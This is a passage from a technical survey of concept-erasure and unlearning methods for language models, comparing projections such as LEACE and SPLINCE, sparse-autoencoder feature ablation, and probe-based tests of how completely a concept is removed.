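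To check what else they had removed, they trained a linear probe to translate each content word separately, a task that requires no syntax. The probe was trained on the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the English sentence. They tested the whole model and two subnetworks, which they found by switching off weights until the remaining network did well on sentence structures missing from the training data. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the probe translated every content word correctly.

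| Network | Unedited | Phrase boundaries removed | Grammatical relations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 90.1 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Subnetwork for new indirect objects | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Subnetwork for new subjects | 88.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

In the whole model, neither edit had an effect larger than the variation between training runs. Removing phrase boundaries lowered the subnetworks' scores by four and seven points, but it reduced their accuracy at translating whole sentences with the new structures to almost zero. The edit therefore preserved most of the information about individual words while disabling an ability that depends on syntax. However, a new probe shows only that this information can still be read, and the rest of the model may no longer use it properly.

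Removing information can improve behaviour. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". When Kumon and Yanaka removed the phrase boundaries for this pattern alone, the subnetwork for new subjects became considerably better at sentences like "The friend in the room broke a cup". They suggest that the subnetwork had relied too heavily on the pattern in its training data. An evaluation that counts every behaviour change as damage would penalise this edit.

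### Protecting a correlated task

If researchers know which correlated task they want to keep, they can build it into the projection. SPLINCE, mentioned earlier, does this. It comes from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, an early version of which calls it SPLICE. Let σ_z be the covariance between the activations and the concept to remove, such as gender, and σ_y their covariance with the task to keep, such as predicting occupation. SPLINCE uses the matrix P that changes the activations least while satisfying two conditions:

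Pσ_z = 0 and Pσ_y = σ_y

LEACE removes an activation's covariance with the concept, σ_z. SPLINCE does this too, but also preserves the activation's covariance with the task label, σ_y. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, σ_z points along (1, 0), and σ_y points along (0.8, 0.6). LEACE changes (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), while SPLINCE changes it to (1.33x₂, x₂).

A later layer might read occupation by computing 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. After LEACE this gives 0.6x₂, whose covariance with occupation is 36% of the original. After SPLINCE it gives 1.67x₂, which keeps the original covariance. The direction of σ_y matters as well as its size, because the later layer's weights are fixed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving the size alone is generally a weaker condition.

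Both edits discard everything except x₂, so SPLINCE keeps no more information about occupation than LEACE does. It amplifies what is left, including the noise. A retrained layer could achieve the same result after LEACE by giving x₂ a larger weight. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same subspace, retraining a linear last layer after either one, without penalising large weights, gives identical predictions. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE then disappears, as does LEACE's advantage over SAL.

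A penalty on large weights restores some of the difference, because it makes the layer less likely to amplify a weak signal. Holstege and colleagues retrained with such a penalty on the biographies and on toxic and harmless comments in three languages. SPLINCE did better than LEACE and SAL when the task and the removed concept were strongly correlated.

The choice of projection matters more when the language model is not retrained. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of Llama models to try to remove the gender that occupations such as "plumber" suggest only by stereotype, while keeping the gender that words such as "waitress" state. They measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word after prompts such as "the plumber wanted that".

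Before the edit, a one-unit increase in an occupation's male stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. After each of the three projections, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. The table gives the corresponding factor for stated gender, which the edit was meant to preserve.

| Projection | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.71 | 20.20 | 19.02 |
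| SAL | 5.90 | 4.81 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 12.14 | 16.32 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 24.27 | 33.24 | 13.43 |

This also compares equally complete removals, since all three projections have the same linear guarantee and reduced the effect of the stereotype by similar amounts. SAL weakened the effect of factual gender the most. SPLINCE left that effect strongest, but still raised it by more than half in the Llama 2 models and lowered it by almost a third in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same.

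Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers. One possible reason is that protecting a correlated task can stretch activations, as described earlier, and push them out of their usual range. In the two-number example, (0, 1) becomes (1.33, 1), which is 67% longer.

### Suppressing features fully or in part

Ablating an SAE feature can also affect other concepts, because a single feature can respond to several. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in Gemma-2-2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 most active features of an SAE with about 16,000 features. Roughly 18% of the listed features appeared on all four lists, compared with 38% for neurons (the activation's ordinary coordinates). The SAE reduced the overlap, but zeroing the most active features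 for nouns would still affect verbs.

They propose suppressing a feature only as far as its current strength points to the target concept. Their method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), uses labelled examples to estimate how often a feature takes each strength under each concept. If a feature has strength x, and the concepts are equally common, the probability that the text belongs to the target concept c is

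π(x) = p(x | c) / [p(x | c₁) + … + p(x | c_k)]

APP multiplies the strength by 1 − π(x), where π(x) is the probability of the target concept given that strength. Suppose the target is sports news, one of four topics. If a strength of 40 indicates a 90% probability of sports, APP reduces the strength to 4. If a strength of 10 is equally likely under all four topics, APP reduces it only to 7.5. APP doesn't change strengths far outside the target concept's usual range.

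Fereidouni and colleagues tested full suppression, APP and three other partial methods on Gemma-2-2B and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table gives results for news topics. The middle columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the target topic and on average across the other topics. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a larger rise means worse predictions.

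| Model and edit | Target topic | Other topics | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, neurons, full | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.91 |
| Gemma, neurons, APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Gemma, features, full | 67.4 | 7.1 | 4.76 |
| Gemma, features, APP | 62.4 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek, neurons, full | 28.7 | 17.1 | 5.67 |
| DeepSeek, neurons, APP | 19.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek, features, full | 50.1 | 30.1 | 30.99 |
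| DeepSeek, features, APP | 50.7 | 2.0 | 4.24 |

The case for partial suppression is strong. In the DeepSeek rows for features, partial suppression with APP had almost the same effect on the target as full suppression but did far less damage to other behaviour. The same was true for types of named entity in Gemma. Accuracy on the target type fell by 54.1 points with APP and 55.3 with full suppression. APP lowered accuracy on the other types by 3.3 points and raised perplexity by 0.16, while full suppression lowered accuracy on those types by 17.1 points and raised perplexity by 3.05.

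The comparison between features and neurons is much less clear, because Fereidouni and colleagues did not match how much each edit removed. In DeepSeek, editing features raised perplexity more than editing neurons did, for every method and dataset. Even in Gemma, APP raised perplexity more with features in 14 of 20 comparisons. But in almost all of these cases, the feature edits also lowered accuracy on the target more. Finding out which has smaller side effects would require adjusting the strength of each edit until both had the same effect on the target.

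All the edits were made to the last layer and only at the token where the model gives its answer. No later layer processed the altered activation, so these results provide little evidence about the side effects of ablating features in middle layers.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

Farrell and colleagues (2024) did edit an earlier layer. They measured how well negative clamping removed knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous biology, and compared it with RMU, the fine-tuning method described earlier. To avoid counting lucky guesses, they used only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. They measured side effects by accuracy on unrelated school and college questions from MMLU and by loss on ordinary web text.

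Clamping SAE features and RMU could lower accuracy on the biology questions by similar amounts in gemma-2-2b-it. At similar levels of removal, clamping lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. These results can differ because average loss on web text may rise only slightly even when the model gets much worse on a small share of passages, such as exam questions. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the side effects of clamping were similar to RMU's or worse, and that SAEs or the way people intervene on them would have to change substantially.

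RMU also biased gemma-2b-it towards option A, which the model chose on 62% of the biology questions after the edit, up from 25% before. Such a bias can lower a model's score without removing its knowledge.

Later methods mostly changed when the clamp acts. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the activation threshold slightly above zero so that very weak activations would no longer trigger the clamp. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 58.6% to 29.9% and on the unrelated questions from 57.1% to 55.2%. RMU, a fine-tuning method, lowered biology accuracy nearly as much, to 31.5%, without reducing accuracy on the unrelated questions.

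A larger change came from Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, whose method checks the whole input before clamping anything:

1. Choose features that are much more active on the unwanted text than on general text.
2. Calculate the share of tokens in the input on which at least one of them is active.
3. If that share is higher than in 95% of general passages, clamp all the chosen features at every token.
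4. Otherwise, leave the input alone.

The method of Muhamed and colleagues would normally leave the model's processing of a history essay unchanged if the essay mentioned a virus only once. To compare it with other methods, they chose the setting for each that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on the unrelated questions. On biology questions that gemma-2-2b-it had originally answered correctly with the answer choices in every order, accuracy fell to 29.6% with their method, 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with the method of Farrell and colleagues.

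This is a clear improvement, but the unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and only the last is close to biology. A method that treated all microbiology as hazardous could do well on this test even if the resulting model couldn't help a medical student with microbiology.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features only to detect the unwanted topic. When a linear classifier trained on the features' activity recognises the topic, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise the model runs unedited. Harmless text is affected only when the classifier triggers by mistake, so the average damage is at most the false-alarm rate times the worst possible damage. If the classifier wrongly triggers on 2% of harmless text, the model's output on the other 98% is unchanged. Li and colleagues report that MMLU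 accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

This method protects other behaviour by leaving the knowledge in the residual stream and only controlling access to it, so it does not remove the concept. It may still help explain the gains of Muhamed and colleagues, since both methods avoid damage by detecting when not to intervene.

Methods that do not ablate SAE features can also have small side effects. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that pushes activations away from the representations of an unwanted topic. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, but lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

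A model can be broken even if its accuracy is low on the target and high elsewhere. A model that answers biology questions with gibberish will fail them, just like one that has lost the relevant knowledge. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends checking target behaviour, retained abilities and the validity of the output together.

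### Acting only when a feature fires

The damage to other behaviour depends on both where a method changes the residual stream and how large each change is. Feature ablation acts only where a chosen feature is active, so its supporters consider it gentler than projection.

Suppose a feature has a decoder direction of length one and is active on 1% of tokens, always with strength 5. Setting it to zero moves the activations on those tokens by 5, so the mean squared change over all tokens is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Clamping it to −300, as Khoriaty and colleagues did in the experiment above, moves them by 305 and gives a mean squared change of about 930. A projection that moved every activation by 3 would give only 9, even though it acts on a hundred times as many tokens.

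Large clamps can also damage performance well beyond the target topic. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, clamping one feature to a negative value to remove cybersecurity knowledge reduced accuracy on school mathematics to 0% in both models. Features chosen for one topic can be active on text about another, and the clamp then changes how the model processes that text too.

Setting features to zero avoids such large changes, but perhaps only because it removes too little. Zero ablation was ineffective at removing biology knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* reports a similar failure to erase knowledge of Harry Potter and baseball from Llama's token embeddings. The researchers found three or four SAE features for each concept, but removing the features' directions left accuracy on the concept unchanged at every strength they tried. The features captured only part of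 what the embeddings contained about the concept. A lack of side effects therefore doesn't show that an edit is a better way to remove a concept.

The LEACE projection changes almost every activation, but in proportion to how far the probe's reading is from its average, so a token with an average reading hardly changes. If unrelated text must stay completely unchanged, a detector could switch a projection on and off, as it does with a clamp.

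The claim is therefore plausible for zero ablation of features that are rarely active outside the target concept, but wrong as a general rule. None of these experiments compared feature ablation with LEACE when both had removed the concept equally completely. A comparison could ablate features until a refitted probe performed as poorly as it does after a given projection, then measure both edited models' next-token loss and performance on a task correlated with the concept. If the probe never performed that poorly, the reconstruction error might contain the rest of the concept, and ablating more features would only add damage.

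## Testing removal with new probes

The quickest way to check an edit is to take the probe that found the concept and run it on the edited activations. If its accuracy falls to chance, this shows only that that probe no longer works, which isn't enough to establish that the edit removed the concept.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-coordinate example to show why removal should be tested with a new probe. Suppose a model writes a label y twice, so that the activation is h = (y, y), and the original probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The original probe now gives every example the same output, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can recover y without error from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, the model fails at its task, and if they use the second, nothing changes. The label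 is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

The example assumes that the probe gives no weight to a perfect copy of the label. A probe with a penalty on large weights would weight both coordinates equally. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), would delete both copies, and so would projecting out the difference of means. But in real activations the copies contain different amounts of noise, so removing the probe's direction leaves some of the label behind, as it did in the earlier INLP examples.

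### Refitting probes in small sequence models

Jiang looked for this problem in models trained to track a quantity through a sequence. In the parity task, the model outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, it outputs the combined effect of successive rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are currently open, up to ten. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that updates a hidden state as it moves through the sequence. Each kind had four training runs per task and 128-dimensional activations.

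Projecting out a probe's direction removed almost none of the information about the label. For parity in Mamba, a probe had an accuracy of 0.987 before the edit, and a probe refitted after the edit reached 0.988. For brackets in the transformer, both accuracies were 1.000. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

Deleting one direction lowered the models' accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but never by more than 4.9% on parity or permutations. Someone who had not refitted the probes might have been misled into concluding that the models use their representation of bracket depth and ignore their representation of parity.

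Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions, stopping earlier if a new probe did no better than chance. The cost to the model is a relative loss:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A loss of 1 means the model can only guess. The table gives averages over the four training runs, with random subspaces of the same dimension as a control. Chance accuracy for the new probe is 0.5 on parity and about 0.17 on permutations.

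| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss, INLP | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
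| Permutations, Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations, LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten rows, INLP reduced relative accuracy by 0.78 to 0.98, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 0.039. This reverses the earlier conclusion that the models did not need these directions. The random control is also stricter than most, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removes 78% of the variance on average.

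The results are less clear about what the models depend on. In seven of the ten rows, at least one run removed the maximum of 100 directions without reducing a new probe to chance. After 100 deletions, the LSTM had lost nearly all its ability to do the task, although a new probe could still read parity from it with 86% accuracy. The two-coordinate example showed the same pattern.

INLP also removes far more directions than necessary. On the data used for fitting, removing one direction for parity, or at most five for permutations, is enough to stop linear probes from recovering the label. The other directions INLP removes may contain information that the model uses for other purposes, and random subspaces don't control for that. Running LEACE on the same networks would help separate the effect of losing the label from the effect of losing this other information.

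A Mamba run on parity was the only run in which INLP reduced a new probe to chance accuracy without making the model perform worse. After 23 deletions, the new probe had an accuracy of 0.514.

On brackets, deleting 100 random directions did serious damage, so Jiang compared deletions of 32. INLP lowered the transformer's score by 0.83 and the two Mamba designs' scores by 0.56 and 0.67, while deleting random directions lowered all three by less than 0.04. The evidence was weaker for the recurrent networks, because deleting random directions lowered the LSTM's score by 0.28 and the GRU's by 0.14.

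Complete removal was harder in larger, pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on parity and brackets, then deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. On parity, the deletions worsened performance by 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while deleting random directions worsened it by only 0.024 and 0.013. New probes still had average accuracies of 0.54 for Pythia and 0.64 for Mamba.

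An ablation can also fail because the researcher deleted the wrong direction. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of one before training a probe, then divide each probe weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to get a direction in the original space. If two coordinates have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the resulting direction is (1, 100), which points almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies. Deleting the parity direction from the pretrained Mamba worsened its performance by only 0.02%, which is unsurprising because that direction contained no more variance than a random direction does on average.

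The probe and the edit must also use the same vector. Mamba's software returns a block's output separately from the residual stream that the block adds it to, so saving only the stream gives the vector from one block earlier. That vector differed from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

### Applying the test to feature ablation

Feature ablation has the same problem when several features encode the same label. Suppose one SAE feature is active on a woman's first name and another on "she", and both contribute to the activation at the end of her biography. If a gender probe relies mostly on the first feature, a method that selects features by their effect on the probe may ablate only that one. The original probe then fails, but a new probe can use the other feature.

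An old probe can also fail because its threshold is out of date. Suppose a coordinate is 2 for women and 0 for men, and the probe's threshold is 1. If the encoder measures the feature's strength as 1.5 for women, ablation subtracts 1.5 and leaves them at 0.5. The old probe now classifies everyone as a man, which is right half the time if the groups are equal in size. A new probe with a threshold of 0.25 makes no mistakes. Scoring the old probe by AUROC would show that the label is still recoverable, because the women still rank above the men, but it would not detect a second copy of the label.

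Several published tests of feature ablation nevertheless reuse the old probe. Targeted probe perturbation, the benchmark test described earlier, scores an ablation by how much it lowers the accuracy of existing class probes. Poduval and colleagues used it to compare their SAE with an ordinary one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used it on Gemma 3 4B to compare SAE features with a dictionary that needs no training. As more entries were ablated, the untrained dictionary matched and then outperformed the SAE. Both comparisons show which edit best disables the existing probes, but the methods might rank differently if new probes were trained after the edit. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that information about the target could still be recovered after the benchmark's standard ablation.

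*ESSI* comes closer to a proper test because its probe uses the full activation. But it trains that probe on unedited activations, so the probe may miss a copy of the concept that it didn't rely on during training.

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained a probe to recognise actions in videos from SAE features alone. They then set the features with the largest probe weights to zero and tested the same probe again. With one SAE, zeroing ten features cut the probe's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. A probe will lose accuracy when the inputs it relies on most are removed, so this test mainly measures how concentrated the probe's weights are. Some of the information might also have remained in the reconstruction error, which was not part of the probe's input.

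Other studies measured the model's output instead. Fereidouni and colleagues define ideal erasure as changing the model's label for texts about the target concept while leaving its labels for other texts unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues relied on changes in the model's answers and on the original probe's output. SHIFT retrained only the occupation classifier, and the document-embedding comparison refitted its probes after a different kind of edit.

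Training a new probe after ablation would take little extra work. A researcher would ablate the features, keep the reconstruction error, train the probe on the full edited activations from one set of texts, and test it on another. Repeating this with equally active random features would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the choice of features. Another probe, trained only on the strengths of the remaining features, would help locate what is left of the concept. If that probe failed while the probe on the full activations succeeded, the remaining information about the concept would probably be in the reconstruction error.

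### What nonlinear probes can still read

A new linear probe can detect only a linear trace of the concept. Jiang also trained small neural networks as probes, and they beat linear probes by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered. But those probes used unedited activations, where the label was already easy to read linearly, so the comparison doesn't show what a neural network could recover after INLP.

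*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* tested this directly for LEACE by training new probes on the edited representations. The probes were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with at least one hidden layer. The first dataset was the biographies, represented by BERT's last layer. The second was a collection of tweets whose "race" label records whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English. The tweet representations came from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji. The third was a set of GloVe word vectors labelled by gender association. The table gives the accuracy of the MLP probes.

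| Concept | Before | After LEACE | Always guessing one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in biographies | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Race in tweets | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |
| Gender of words | 100% | 96.3% | 50.0% |

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, so these figures don't contradict it. They show that the guarantee offers little protection if someone can train even a small neural network on the edited vectors, because an MLP can use differences that remain after the two groups have the same mean.

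LEACE made gender harder to learn from the representations, which accuracy alone does not show. The researchers also measured description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who has the representations and must learn to predict gender from them. The description is short when a probe learns quickly from a few examples. For 100,000 biographies, LEACE increased the length from 2.7 to 15.7 thousand bits. Sending every label without any prediction would take about 100 thousand bits, so gender was still far from hidden.

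### What nonlinear erasure gains and costs

LEOPARD, the method that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces, looks for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same for each class. It measures the difference between two distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within and between groups. The similarity of two points x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

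where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is

average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

This measure detects differences between distributions that the difference of means misses. In the earlier one-coordinate example, all the women are at 0, half the men are at −1 and half are at +1. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 1 among the women, 0.568 among the men and 0.607 between the groups. The squared discrepancy is 1 + 0.568 − 1.213 = 0.355, even though the means are equal. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

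LEOPARD adjusts the projection by gradient descent to reduce this number, after the user has chosen how many dimensions to keep. It works better after an orthogonal version of LEACE has made the means equal. When the researchers kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, an MLP identified gender with 82.1% accuracy after LEOPARD alone, but only 55.9% after both steps.

The next table shows the damage this caused on the biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that pass each representation through a trained neural network to remove the concept. Both columns give the accuracy of new MLPs.

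| Edit | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 350 dimensions kept | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 250 kept | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Always guessing the commonest class | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing accuracy on gender to below 60% required deleting 518 dimensions, which lowered accuracy on occupation by about ten points. LEACE barely lowered accuracy on occupation, but an MLP could still predict gender almost as well as before. Some of the loss on occupation is unavoidable on this dataset, because accuracy on gender cannot fall below 62% while occupation remains perfectly predictable.

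The tweets show the damage from removal without that correlation, because the data balance race and sentiment against each other. LEACE and LEOPARD together reduced accuracy on race to 57.2%, but also reduced accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM did better on both, with 53.7% on race and 73.9% on sentiment. A projection can delete only whole directions, so it may have to discard a lot when a concept is spread nonlinearly across the space. A neural network can reshape the space instead. But *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* argues that such networks only approximately destroy information, whereas a projection truly discards the dimensions it deletes.

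None of these methods guarantees protection against every nonlinear probe. The accuracies are for one type of MLP with a short training schedule, and a different classifier might do better. Jiang cites earlier work in which a concept was protected against one nonlinear probe but another could still recover it.

The signal that a nonlinear probe finds after removal may also be much weaker than the original, and too fragile to matter much. *Hidden not Deleted* studied networks that had learned to suppress a feature during further training, without any outside edit. Linear probes were close to chance afterward, but a classifier made of decision trees still detected the feature with an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. Adding random noise to the suppressed activations, at 10% of the activations' typical size before suppression, reduced the trees' score to about 0.50. When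 the same noise was added before suppression, the score was still 0.915. The researchers present this as a stress test because such noise may not occur naturally.

### Concepts that remain readable within groups

A new probe can score at chance across a whole dataset even when the concept is still easy to read within one group. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that this could happen with gender among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage and proves that, for linear scores, it follows from removing a concept that is correlated with a task while keeping the task readable.

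LEACE shows how this happens in a small example. Suppose half the people are women, and that 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, with everyone else a surgeon. The activation has two coordinates, o and g, where o is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and g is 1 for women and 0 for men. LEACE changes it to

(o − 0.8(g − 0.5), 0.5)

The second coordinate is now constant. The first takes four values:

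| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Surgeons | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The average for women is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the average for men is also 0.5, so LEACE's guarantee holds. A threshold at 0.5 still separates nurses from surgeons perfectly. But within each occupation, every woman is 0.8 below every man, so anyone who knows the occupation can identify gender perfectly. LEACE had to create this gap because most women are nurses and most men are surgeons, which would otherwise make the two averages differ.

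*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested for the problem with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. A hospital might share the model's representations of its X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had received a chest tube. In 19,237 X-rays, 88% of those with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

After LEACE, the data passed two standard audits. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The other audit compared an attack on new patients with what the diagnosis alone reveals. Ranking patients only by whether they have a pneumothorax gives an AUROC of

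0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11)/2 ≈ 0.886

An attacker with only the edited representation reached 0.804. This is below 0.886, so the audit found no sign that the representation revealed anything beyond the diagnosis.

The researchers then gave the attacker the diagnosis as well and measured how well it could identify tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.870 before LEACE. The attacker could still infer a good deal about the patient's treatment from the representation, although the representation had passed both audits.

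Most of that leakage was probably nonlinear. The score of 0.771 was the better of two probes, a logistic regression and an MLP, and logistic regression alone reached only 0.606. Part of the linear leakage came from testing on patients not used to fit LEACE. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same representations they tested, logistic regression reached 0.564 for one diagnosis group and 0.530 for the other. So the within-group linear leakage that the theory predicts was present but small.

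They repeated the test on 85 pairs of facial attributes in CelebA, using four general image models. After LEACE, linear probes on new faces had average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, while MLPs reached 0.863 to 0.903. Within groups, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance.

A variant called TC-LEACE deletes the difference between the concept's classes separately within each task group. In the nurse and surgeon example, it would leave a representation that contains only occupation. Gender would then be unreadable among nurses and among surgeons, but guessing it from occupation would still be right 90% of the time. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE preserved the diagnosis much better than LEACE. A linear probe for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.907 before any edit, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. But within diagnosis groups, the best attack on the removed concept reached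 0.767, almost the same as after LEACE, because neither method prevents an MLP from recovering the concept.

### A single score for completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity in a score they call reliability. In their test, BERT fills in a missing verb, such as "locks" or "lock" after "the boy with the keys". The edit is meant to remove the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and preserve that of the nearer noun, "keys". Two separately trained validation probes predict these properties before and after the edit.

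Both measures use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the removed property has k possible values, then

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × distance from equal probabilities

Suppose the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after the edit. That is 0.3 away from 0.5, where both options are equally likely, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the other probe's probabilities to the largest possible change. If that probe's probability for "plural" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

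Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two averages over all the test sentences. At its best setting in BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.331 and a selectivity of 0.779, so its reliability was

2 × 0.331 × 0.779 / (0.331 + 0.779) = 0.464

The ordinary average would be 0.555. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so an edit that does nothing cannot get a good score just by being perfectly selective.

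R-LACE scored slightly lower, at 0.429. AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers to switch a property to its other value instead of removing it, scored 0.835 with perfect completeness. Canby and colleagues conclude that switching is much more reliable than removal for testing what a model uses.

That comparison depends on never training the validation probes on edited activations. Suppose a coordinate is usually 8 for singular subjects and 12 for plural ones, and an orthogonal projection sets it to 0 for both. A probe with a threshold at 10 would then classify every subject as singular with high confidence. Completeness would be close to zero, even though number could no longer be recovered from that coordinate. Switching has an advantage here because it moves activations towards values the probe was trained on. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar activations may explain the low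 scores for removal, but they see this as a problem with removal itself, since no real sentence has a subject without a number.

They also have a good reason not to refit the probes. BERT's later layers cannot adapt to the edit, so a refitted probe may find information that BERT would not use. Jiang's test measures whether a newly trained probe can still recover the label, while the reliability score estimates how a model trained on normal activations would respond. But BERT may use different directions from the validation probe. In the two-coordinate example, the validation probe might use only the first copy of the label while BERT uses the second.

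For refitted validation probes, the completeness formula has to use a different target, and Canby and colleagues recommend the actual frequencies instead of equal probabilities. In the test data, 69.8% of subjects were singular, so if an edit removed all information about number, a new probe would learn to predict "singular" with a probability of about 0.698. Measured against equal probabilities, completeness would be only 0.60, even though the removal was perfect.

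The scores also depend on the type of validation probe. Their main results use MLPs. With linear validation probes, INLP and R-LACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the methods ranked largely the same. After a linear edit, an MLP can detect remaining nonlinear traces of both the target and the property that the edit was meant to preserve.

Selectivity also depends on which other property the test checks. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* uses the same score for methods that change a property's value in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. In one group of tests, the property to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition, such as "of" or "in". Several methods had perfect selectivity on some of these tests, meaning a probe could still identify the preposition, but the edits could still have damaged the meaning of the sentence.

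## Testing removal in later layers and in behaviour

A refitted probe tests for the concept only at the edited layer. A later layer may write the concept back into the residual stream.

### How an erased concept returns

Suppose a researcher removes gender after layer 5, but only from the activation at the last token of a biography. The activations at "she" and "her" still contain gender, so an attention head in layer 6 can copy it from those positions to the last token.

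Later layers can also recompute a concept from what the edit left behind. In the earlier one-coordinate example, with women at 0 and men at −1 or +1, LEACE changes nothing, but an MLP can make the difference linear with two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, and the other outputs −x when x is negative. If the layer writes their sum along an unused direction, women are at 0 in that direction and men are at 1, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly.

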